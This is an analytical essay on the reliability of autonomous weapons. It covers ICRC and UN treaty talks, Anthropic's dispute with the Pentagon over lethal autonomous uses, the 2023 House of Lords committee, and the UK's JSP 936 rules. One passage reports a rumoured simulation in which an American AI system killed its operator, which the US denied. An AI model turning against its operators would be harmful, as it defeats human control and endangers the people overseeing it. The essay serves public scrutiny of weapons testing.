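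The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts all others. It argues that existing law requires attackers to direct their attacks at military targets and limit the effects, and that people cannot do either if they cannot foresee what a weapon will hit or what will happen when it does. Banning unpredictable weapons would turn this general duty into a specific rule.

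The reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people are different. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Better testing would not resolve the second concern, since a weapon that recognises people reliably could be even more attractive to a government that wants to use it against protesters.

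Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that these weapons could reduce harm in war. The delegate also said that states should choose their own methods of human control, according to the automatic transcript published in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that the UN group's references to human control and judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

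This reply has a fair logical point. Using a weapon is already illegal if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires, and a new ban that went further might outlaw weapons that people can use lawfully. But each state now applies the general rule for itself, usually in a secret review, and a state that wants a weapon may be too ready to judge its effects foreseeable. A specific treaty would give other states a common standard to argue from.

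A treaty ban on "unpredictable" weapons would be hard to apply, because the word can refer to the machine, its surroundings or its effects, and all three are matters of degree. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a drone is unpredictable, but they would be less likely to disagree about how many missiles it carries or how long it can fly. The ICRC's proposed restrictions may therefore protect civilians more dependably than the ban.

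### Predictability in the UN text

The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members restrict or ban particular weapons by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, the group met formally for 30 days to discuss possible elements of an agreement. It added and removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" as it revised its drafts.

The December 2025 draft did not mention predictability or reliability. It would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires. It also called for realistic testing and barred the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that participants noticed in January that the earlier language on predictability and reliability was missing.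 A new draft in July restored it, requiring a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. That draft also required traceability and explainability, so that people could reconstruct how a system had reached its output.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September without these requirements. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed them on the last day, in nearly 15 hours of closed talks. They also deleted a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Britain warmly welcomed the report.

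The deletion matters less for tightly restricted weapons. A drone confined to a small, empty area can have predictable effects even with a poor recogniser, so a rule about effects is enough. But if the drone searches a busy road, nobody can predict its effects without knowing how often the recogniser makes mistakes, and the deleted words would have explicitly required that evidence. They would not have set a figure, since each state could have decided what "adequately" meant.

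The report still calls for human control and judgement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the report's measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as weaker than the progress made in the talks, but a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

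The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty at the conference, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Under the consensus rule, any one of these three could block a treaty. The conference did not restore the requirements for predictability and reliability, though states can propose them again during the two years.

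### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also restrict weapons by refusing to let its product control them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

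Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. He accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions, and described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

The refusal did not keep Claude out of targeting. IANS cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person checking 1,000 targets around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each, and ten people sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. A rule against full autonomy therefore guarantees little human control unless enough people check the model's suggestions.

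The Pentagon answered that the law, not the supplier, should set the limits. On 4 March 2026 it notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The label is usually associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Amodei and the Pentagon both made arguments about dependability. Amodei's would be easier to assess if he specified a failure rate, a task and the conditions, because a model that plans a whole attack needs different tests from one that only steers a drone. But whoever wants to field a weapon normally has to show that it works, and a lawful use can still be unreliable. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary. Any reviewer would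 worry about a weapon whose software someone else can change. Freezing and retesting each version would deal with unannounced changes, but not with restrictions already built into the model.

The Pentagon had issued the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a Californian court cancelled one designation because it violated the company's right to free speech, The Vanguard USA reports. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and held that the case depended on what Anthropic does, not why. The judges did not need to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

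Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It complained that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling stands unless the judges agree to rehear the case.

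## The House of Lords committee of 2023 and what followed

The British Parliament examined autonomous weapons before the Ministry of Defence had published detailed rules for military AI. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, set up its AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023 at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. Computer Weekly reported that the inquiry covered how armed forces could use such weapons safely and reliably. The committee began taking evidence in March, heard 35 witnesses, received nearly 70 written submissions and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December.

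The figures come from *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns for international controls on these weapons and gave evidence to the inquiry. The group complained that the committee's members came entirely from the "core of the UK's political and military establishment" and that some struggled with the technical concepts. The members did include a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and a former head of the armed forces, Lord Houghton. But the committee also had two specialist advisers, Muffy Calder and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute. Drone Wars UK expected the government to find it difficult to sidestep recommendations from people with such credibility.

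### What the committee concluded about reliability

*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK government, 2024) reproduces all 36 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations. In the most important one on reliability, the committee says that testing an autonomous weapon against every scenario "may be impossible" but that only weapons that meet "sufficient, context appropriate standards of reliability and predictability" should enter use, and these two points are hard to reconcile.

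The conclusions do not explain how an official could know that a weapon meets such standards without testing it in every situation. The words "context appropriate" suggest part of the answer, which is to approve the weapon for fewer situations. Five factors, such as light and distance, with four settings each produce 1,024 combinations. Allowing only two settings for each factor leaves 32, few enough for testers to try each one many times, although they still cannot test for a factor that nobody has thought of.

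The committee asked the government to develop standards for testing autonomous weapons. These would cover the quality and quantity of data, human-machine interaction, transparency and resilience. It was particularly worried about data, because real-world examples for training these weapons are scarce and often poor. Outside suppliers of models may also not let the buyer inspect the training data. The committee therefore wanted continuous audits of datasets and, where appropriate, independent certification.

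The committee listed the factors that determine whether there is enough human control: how complex and transparent the weapon is, how well the operator is trained, and when, where and for how long the weapon operates. Operators should know a weapon's limitations and be able to override it. An operator needs to know, for example, that the drone over the road misjudges vehicles against a low sun, but not how its software calculates a confidence score.

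The committee also wanted the government to compare autonomous weapons with "non-AI-enabled and human-operated systems", including how often those fail. This is a sensible request, but it requires a lot of testing. Suppose a human crew makes two errors in 100 trials and an autonomous drone makes one. Even if the two were equally reliable, the crew would make at least two of the three errors half the time. If the true error rates were 2% and 1%, testers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

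The committee also thought that too little was being done to protect British systems from interference, and warned against a "sole-ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side will have such weapons. Results from a test range with no opponent are therefore weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in battle.

The committee asked the government to show Parliament that it could carry out legal reviews of autonomous weapons, particularly ones that keep learning after delivery. It wanted thresholds that would trigger a new review. It also wanted buyers to set clear criteria for each system in advance, and to monitor and enforce them after deployment with regular independent audits.

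### What it left open

None of the committee's 36 conclusions gives a failure rate or a confidence level, so "sufficient" reliability has no definite meaning. No single figure would suit every weapon, but the committee could have asked the ministry to set a figure for each weapon before testing and to name the person who chose it. Without such a requirement, a minister can truthfully tell Parliament that a weapon met the standard even if the standard was low.

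The conclusions also contain no method for recognising a malfunction during use. The committee had heard Taddeo's proposal for a comparison system but did not recommend it or an alternative. The audits it recommended would help with slow problems, such as a fleet whose accuracy declines over months, but not in time for an operator who has 20 seconds to notice that a drone has selected the wrong vehicle.

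The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee also did not decide how to balance different kinds of control. Its short public summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), calls for human control at every stage from design to deployment, "particularly" when a weapon selects and attacks targets. That could mean having a person approve each attack, or it could mean van Diggelen's prior control. The two place very different demands on a recogniser, since only approval of each attack lets a person catch its mistakes.

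### The government's reply

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government replied on 21 February 2024. It often agreed with a recommendation without promising to carry it out. For the recommendations most relevant to dependability, the table shows separately what the government agreed with and what it promised to do, with paragraph numbers from the committee's report.

| Recommendation | Agreed in principle? | What the government committed itself to |
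|---|---|---|
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons (54) | No | Nothing |
| Audit datasets and certify them independently where appropriate (80) | Yes, on the importance of good data | Examining options for making suppliers' models more transparent |
| Develop standards for testing autonomous weapons (91) | Yes, on rigorous testing | Reviewing existing standards and updating them "as necessary" |
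| Keep human control from design to deployment (103) | Yes | Human involvement that varies with the context |
| Train operators in a weapon's limits (104) | Yes, with a slight qualification | Including technical skills, law and ethics in training, and exploring licences for operators |
| Compare weapons with human-operated systems (122) | Yes, on the need for research | Research into where AI does better, with priority for teams of people and machines |
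| Make British systems resilient (123) | Yes | Nothing new, since it cited work already under way |
| Set thresholds for new weapons reviews (183) | Yes, on adapting the reviews | No threshold, though a new review "would be appropriate" after material changes |
| Explain how ethical principles will apply in practice (212) | Yes | Publishing a directive on dependable AI |
| Monitor and audit systems after deployment (236) | Yes, on reforming procurement | Examining options for outside expertise, possibly an independent body |
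| Publish the ethics panel's papers (247) | Yes | Publishing its minutes, membership and terms of reference |

Only the promises to publish the directive and the panel's papers were specific enough for an outsider to check later. The ministry published both, although the directive came out months late. A promise to "examine options" is much safer for a government, because it can examine an option, reject it and still have kept its word.

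The reply on testing relied on the claim that the ministry already had "robust and effective" processes for new weapons. Those processes may well work for missiles and radars, but the committee was asking about learned software, and the reply contained no evidence that they worked for that. It did contain two useful concessions: testers should assess the whole team of people and machines, including its training and precautions, and a change in the operating environment may require a model to be retrained and therefore retested.

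The government also illustrated what it meant by context, saying that a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban area would. This fits the evidence on Phalanx, whose targets are easier to distinguish at sea, but the government did not explain in its reply how much more testing a weapon would need before the ministry allowed its use in a city.

### Why the government refused a definition

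The government feared that campaigners and hostile states would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It argued that a ban might even cover weapons that commanders had prevented from acting autonomously, because the definition would be based on what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls on it. It also said that existing law prohibits the outcomes that worried the committee.

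This is a reasonable concern for diplomats, but it doesn't help the people who organise testing, because a standard for autonomous weapons needs a rule about which weapons it covers. The ministry could have adopted a definition for that purpose and stated that it had no bearing on a treaty, though others might have quoted it anyway.

Ministers also use the term "fully autonomous" without defining it. The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, told the Lords in April 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. In the same debate Lord Hamilton, a committee member, pointed out that most major Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, which can find and fire at targets completely automatically. When it operates this way, Phalanx arguably counts as fully autonomous under the committee's proposed wording. Minto's assurance may be true under some other definition, but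 Parliament cannot check it without knowing which definition he meant.

In *Proceed in Harmony*, Drone Wars UK welcomed the concessions on testing but called the government's response "a public relations document", arguing that it merely described what the government had already planned. The promised directive is some evidence for this, since work on it was well advanced when the response came out. But a plan that predates an inquiry can still be good, and the directive turned out to be much more demanding than the response.

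### The debate of April 2024

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, gave the government's response "two cheers", according to *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. He complained that the government had given no detail on how it would create standards for data quality, human-machine interaction, transparency and resilience, all of which the committee had wanted the testing standards to cover.

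Lord Houghton complained that many witnesses had been negative, that some were "technical doom-mongers", and that others had turned a practical problem of battlefield management into an enormously complicated ethical one. He said the technical evidence had also varied so much that members never quite stopped fearing they had missed "some killer fact". He asked the minister not to let undue caution hold back progress. Houghton declared advisory roles with three companies that have an interest in military AI.

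The experts disagreed, but not all of them were pessimistic. One witness said in a session published by the UK Parliament that incoming weapons are so fast that "there is no way of having a human in the loop", and that modern defence needs this level of autonomy. Another, in a different UK Parliament transcript, asked for testing and "demonstrable reliability". These views are compatible, because the less time a crew has to correct a weapon, the more the army depends on tests done beforehand. Several of the more cautious witnesses also gave practical advice, such as freezing a model before delivery.

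Earl Attlee, who largely agreed with the government, described a case that many tests would score wrongly. A drone finds an enemy armoured battalion with its vehicles parked close together in the open, without camouflage, while the soldiers sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that enemy units were falling apart would conclude that this one had given up. The drone might identify every tank correctly and attack. Testers who check only whether the drone hit an enemy tank would record a success, so they need to include scenes in which the drone should leave a real tank alone.

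Attlee also thought that armies would use full autonomy anyway in a war for survival. If jamming cuts the link between operators and their drones, an army whose drones can choose their own targets will either let them do so or suffer heavy losses. This is a good reason to test the autonomous mode thoroughly even if current policy is to keep it switched off, because soldiers may otherwise first use it while losing a battle.

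Baroness Hodgson doubted that any amount of testing could prove a system reliable before deployment. She mentioned the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of British sub-postmasters over losses that existed only in faulty accounting software. The comparison is also apt because the Post Office insisted for years that its software was dependable, and the people it accused could not get the evidence to prove otherwise.

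Hamilton wanted armed forces to learn from each other's failures, as airlines do. During the inquiry, newspapers reported that an American AI system had killed its operator in a simulation. The committee asked the United States and was told it had never happened. Hamilton was not sure what to believe. Without a shared record of incidents, outsiders may be unable to tell a real failure from a false rumour.

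Lord Mitchell had pushed for a formal process to keep the report up to date and said the government had "totally ignored" the request. To show how quickly the subject had moved, he pointed out that Nvidia, whose chips run many AI systems, appeared in the report only in a footnote but was by then the third most valuable company on the American stock market.

Minto called the recommendations on testing "eminently sensible" and promised to review and update the ministry's procedures as necessary. He said the ministry had about 250 AI projects under way or about to start. He did not offer the testing standards that Lisvane had asked about or the review mechanism that Mitchell wanted. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the Labour opposition, suggested an agreed framework instead of a definition. Labour won the general election that July, so the ministry published its new rules under a Labour government.

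### What JSP 936 requires

The rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. As a Joint Service Publication, it gives instructions to the whole ministry and all the armed forces. The public version of its first part is dated November 2024. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. It covers nearly every kind of AI, from personnel software to weapons, so it does not depend on the disputed definition of an autonomous weapon. A weapon that runs on simple fixed rules may fall outside it, though older British standards for safety and software would still apply. The Patriot's errors in 2003 show that such weapons also need careful testing.

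JSP 936 requires each project to set its own performance targets and show that the system meets them in the conditions of use. It deliberately provides no scale of dependability. Projects must demonstrate more confidence in a system when people rely on it more heavily or its failure would do more harm, and the official who owns the risk judges whether the evidence is good enough. These requirements come close to supplying what the committee's conclusions lacked. A team developing the drone over the road would have to write down a target, such as one wrong engagement per 1,000 non-target vehicles, and show that the drone meets it. However, the document does not oblige the team to publish the target or to set it before seeing the results.

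The committee had asked for reliability and predictability. JSP 936 defines reliability as behaviour that meets the intended outcomes within acceptable limits, and adds that outputs need not be "entirely predictable". To make up for some of the lost predictability, it requires measures that constrain a system's behaviour, such as limits on place, time or function.

Several other requirements address faults that tests often miss. Testers must try a system at the edges of its permitted conditions and show that it behaves safely beyond them. After retraining, they must repeat old tests as well as run new ones. If the test hardware or setting differs from what the system will have in service, they must analyse the differences. Project teams must also consider failures that spread from one system to another.

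JSP 936 explains why machine-learning software is hard to check. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back again, but in machine learning they often can't. For riskier systems, officials should therefore record why they chose AI over an older technology. If the uncertainty about a system is too great, they must not use AI.

### "Globally at least equivalent"

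JSP 936 allows a comparison with existing systems, much as the committee recommended. Where the existing performance is acceptable, a project may aim to be "Globally At Least Equivalent" to it. If "globally" means overall, a system could pass this test while performing much worse than the existing one in some conditions. Suppose pilots attack the wrong target 2% of the time in any weather, while a drone does so 1% of the time in clear air and 11% of the time in haze. If one mission in ten takes place in haze, the drone's overall error rate is also 2% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%), so it passes, although in haze it is more than five times as likely as the pilots to attack the wrong target.

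The document also allows for individual wrong outputs in some systems, provided the overall outcome is acceptable. This is sensible for a system that sorts thousands of images for an analyst, but one wrong output from a weapon may kill a family, and good results elsewhere do not make up for that.

### Who approves, and who stops a weapon

Who approves a project depends on its risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Projects with the two highest ratings go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Those with the next rating go to a defence-wide committee, and individual organisations such as the Army can usually deal with those rated in the lowest two. JSP 936 singles out AI with "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, for special attention, but does not make clear whether every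 such project must go to the ministry's AI policy unit or only the riskier ones.

Officials rate the risk that remains assuming all the safeguards are "working as intended", so they can underestimate it if the safeguards work less well. Suppose a weapon would make ten wrong attacks a year without supervision. If officials assume that operators stop 90% of them, one remains. If tired crews stop only 30%, seven remain, and the weapon might have needed more senior approval.

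The rule on withdrawal is stricter than anything the committee proposed. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This works only if the bounds are written down and someone is monitoring the system. JSP 936 requires people to monitor a system's performance and surroundings at an "appropriate rate", but it doesn't specify a method or a threshold for raising an alarm. The committee's gap on malfunction therefore remains partly open, particularly for drones that destroy their own records on impact.

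JSP 936 treats training as essential for users to understand a system's limits and adjust their trust in it to the conditions. Training should cover unusual situations in which the crew has to fall back on another way of working. This would have helped crews such as the Patriot operators of 2003, who had drilled mainly in routine engagements. The document sets no pass mark, and when it was published the ministry had no competency profiles for AI-specific roles.

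The ministry's requirements on data went further than its reply had promised. Suppliers must document the source of all training and test data. Training, test and verification data must be separate, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. These requirements could be hard to enforce, because many suppliers start from a large general-purpose model whose training images they did not collect and cannot list. The requirements do not include independent certification of datasets, which the committee had wanted where appropriate.

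JSP 936 also sets no threshold for a new weapons review. It tells project teams to seek legal advice at the beginning and at relevant later stages, and leaves them to judge which stages are relevant. It does not ban weapons that learn during use, which worried the committee most in this context. Instead, it requires procedures to keep their behaviour acceptable, which is much harder than freezing the model.

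### From an "aiming point" to practice

The ministry did not expect immediate compliance. A cover note calls JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. Some flexibility is necessary in such a fast-changing field, but it makes the word "must" less binding than it looks. Parliament would need to know which requirements a particular weapon had not yet met, and a general statement that the ministry follows JSP 936 would not show this.

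The ministry had begun applying the new rules before the public version appeared. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed the ministry's ethics panel in May 2024 on their efforts to apply them. The minutes, which outsiders can read partly because of the Lords committee, include the remark that "Responsible AI is not free". Budgets have to cover training, skills and technical checks as well as the systems themselves.

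The UK Ministry of Defence published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*, in October 2025. By then 17 organisations, including the Army, Royal Navy and Royal Air Force, had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, who must supply annual statements backed by auditable evidence. The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and governance. Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI.

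This is progress in assigning responsibility, but it doesn't show whether any weapon is reliable. The senior officers make sure that others test and certify systems, so they depend on the quality of the evidence they receive. An organisation could have an excellent officer and complete paperwork without ever having flown its drone in haze.

Suppliers have also received more guidance. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that covers a system from design to use and indicates what evidence the ministry expects. The second part of JSP 936 contains the method for assessing ethical risk, but the public cannot currently read it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials have applied the method correctly, even though the risk rating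 determines who approves a weapon.

Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, review the requirements of JSP 936 and examine the practical difficulties of implementing them. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, examine the law and what government and industry should each do. They note that the ministry has published detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI.

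### Buying faster

British policy in 2026 has put more weight on speed. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that in April the ministry opened a three-month fast lane for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. On 10 June the Defence Secretary and other leaders wrote to all defence personnel about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries (UK Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026).

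Six and a half years is far too long for software that may be out of date within months, and the Lords committee had criticised slow and bureaucratic procurement. But if testers can present a drone with 50 non-target vehicles each working day, the 2,995 faultless trials needed to show an error rate below 0.1% take 12 weeks, almost the whole three months. Those three months cover only the award of the contract, so the tests can come afterwards. The contract then has to state the required error rate and what happens if the drone fails, because a ministry that has already paid for 1,000 drones will find it harder to reject them.

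### Who checks now

Parliament has not repeated the Lords inquiry. The Lords appointed the committee for a single investigation, and the House of Lords' *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* page lists no current inquiries. According to the UK Parliament, a later House of Commons report on defence AI left out autonomous weapons to avoid duplicating the Lords' work, and concentrated on Britain's ability to develop and use the technology. That division of labour was fair at the time, but it meant that the Commons inquiry did not follow up the missing test standards.

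Some scrutiny has continued less formally. On 8 September 2025 Clement-Jones and the MP Allison Gardner chaired a session on AI-enabled weapons, which the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence summarises in *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). Such groups bring together interested members of both houses, but unlike select committees they have no formal power to demand that a minister attend or produce test results.

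Britain has insisted less on reliability abroad than in its own rules. In September 2026 it warmly welcomed the UN expert group's report, from which diplomats had just removed the requirement that autonomous weapons be adequately predictable and reliable. JSP 936 is a ministry document that officials can rewrite without a vote in Parliament, and it does not bind anyone else's weapons, though the government can argue that it and existing law already bind British forces.

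The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. Three changes would address much of what the Lords left unresolved: setting each weapon's performance target before its tests begin, defining when a retrained model needs a new legal review, and telling Parliament which compulsory requirements a weapon does not yet meet. The reports to Parliament could be private where necessary, since the government told the committee in 2024 that it would share suitable information about classified programmes through appropriate channels.
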